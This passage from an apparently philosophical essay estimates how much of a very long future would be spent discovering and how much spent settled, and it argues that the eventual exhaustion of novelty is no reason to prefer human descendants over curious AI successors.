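Counting thoughts instead of years doesn't change this much. An agent following Dyson's cooling schedule would think fastest at the start, but its first million years would still contain only about one part in 500 trillion of all the thinking it did in 10<sup>50</sup> years.

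If discovery plateaus early, the value of the whole future depends almost entirely on the settled part. Even if a settled year is worth only a trillionth as much as a year of discovery, the settled years together are worth 10<sup>32</sup> times as much as the million years of discovery before them. If a settled year is worth nothing, almost the whole future is worthless. If it is worse than nothing, the agent would do better to stop, as EM did when she refused the elixir.

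The result is very different if discoveries thin out slowly. Under Rescher's law with constant effort, a civilisation makes the same number of first-rate discoveries each time its age grows tenfold. At ten discoveries per tenfold increase, it makes 500 by year 10<sup>50</sup>. If they come at random moments, the last typically arrives with about 15 percent of that time left, and only that final part is settled. At a thousand per tenfold increase, the settled part is typically less than 0.2 percent.

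The waits between discoveries would be enormous, however. At ten discoveries per stretch, the last ten would be nearly 10<sup>49</sup> years apart on average. If the agent made steady progress on a problem or learned smaller things during the wait, it would not be in stasis. But someone who thinks only first-rate discoveries make life worthwhile would find this future almost as empty as one with an early plateau.

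### Human and artificial successors

The prospect that curious AIs would eventually have nothing left to discover is not a reason for humanity to refuse to give way to them, because our own descendants would face the same limits. The cosmological horizon would enclose them too, they would have no more energy than the AIs, and Gödel's theorem applies to any formal system they might use. Descendants with ordinary brains would have less memory and might never make many of the discoveries the AIs could, while those who enlarged their minds enough to keep up would run out of problems just as fast.

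AIs' discoveries might level off earlier than those of human descendants just because AIs work faster. Human descendants would then spend more years making discoveries without discovering more. They would also have children who were curious about what their parents already knew, but AIs could create such minds too. The fact that novelty runs out is therefore not, on its own, a reason to prefer human descendants to curious AI successors.

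The strongest reply is that beings who value more than discovery lose less when it ends. Suppose discovery provides a tenth of what makes life good for our descendants, and friendship, love, music and play provide the rest. When discovery stops, they keep nine-tenths of the value of each year, whereas successors who valued only discovery would lose all of it. If discovery ended early, this difference would last for almost the whole future.

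The reply gives a good reason to want successors who care about many things, but it doesn't show that they must be human. When novelty ran short, AIs that valued friendship and music would keep as much as our descendants would, while a human civilisation devoted only to science would lose as much as the narrowest machines. Humans are also at a disadvantage because they can suffer from tedium, as EM did. A machine that couldn't get bored would avoid this, but if it also lacked friendship and pleasure, the rest of its future might contain nothing good.
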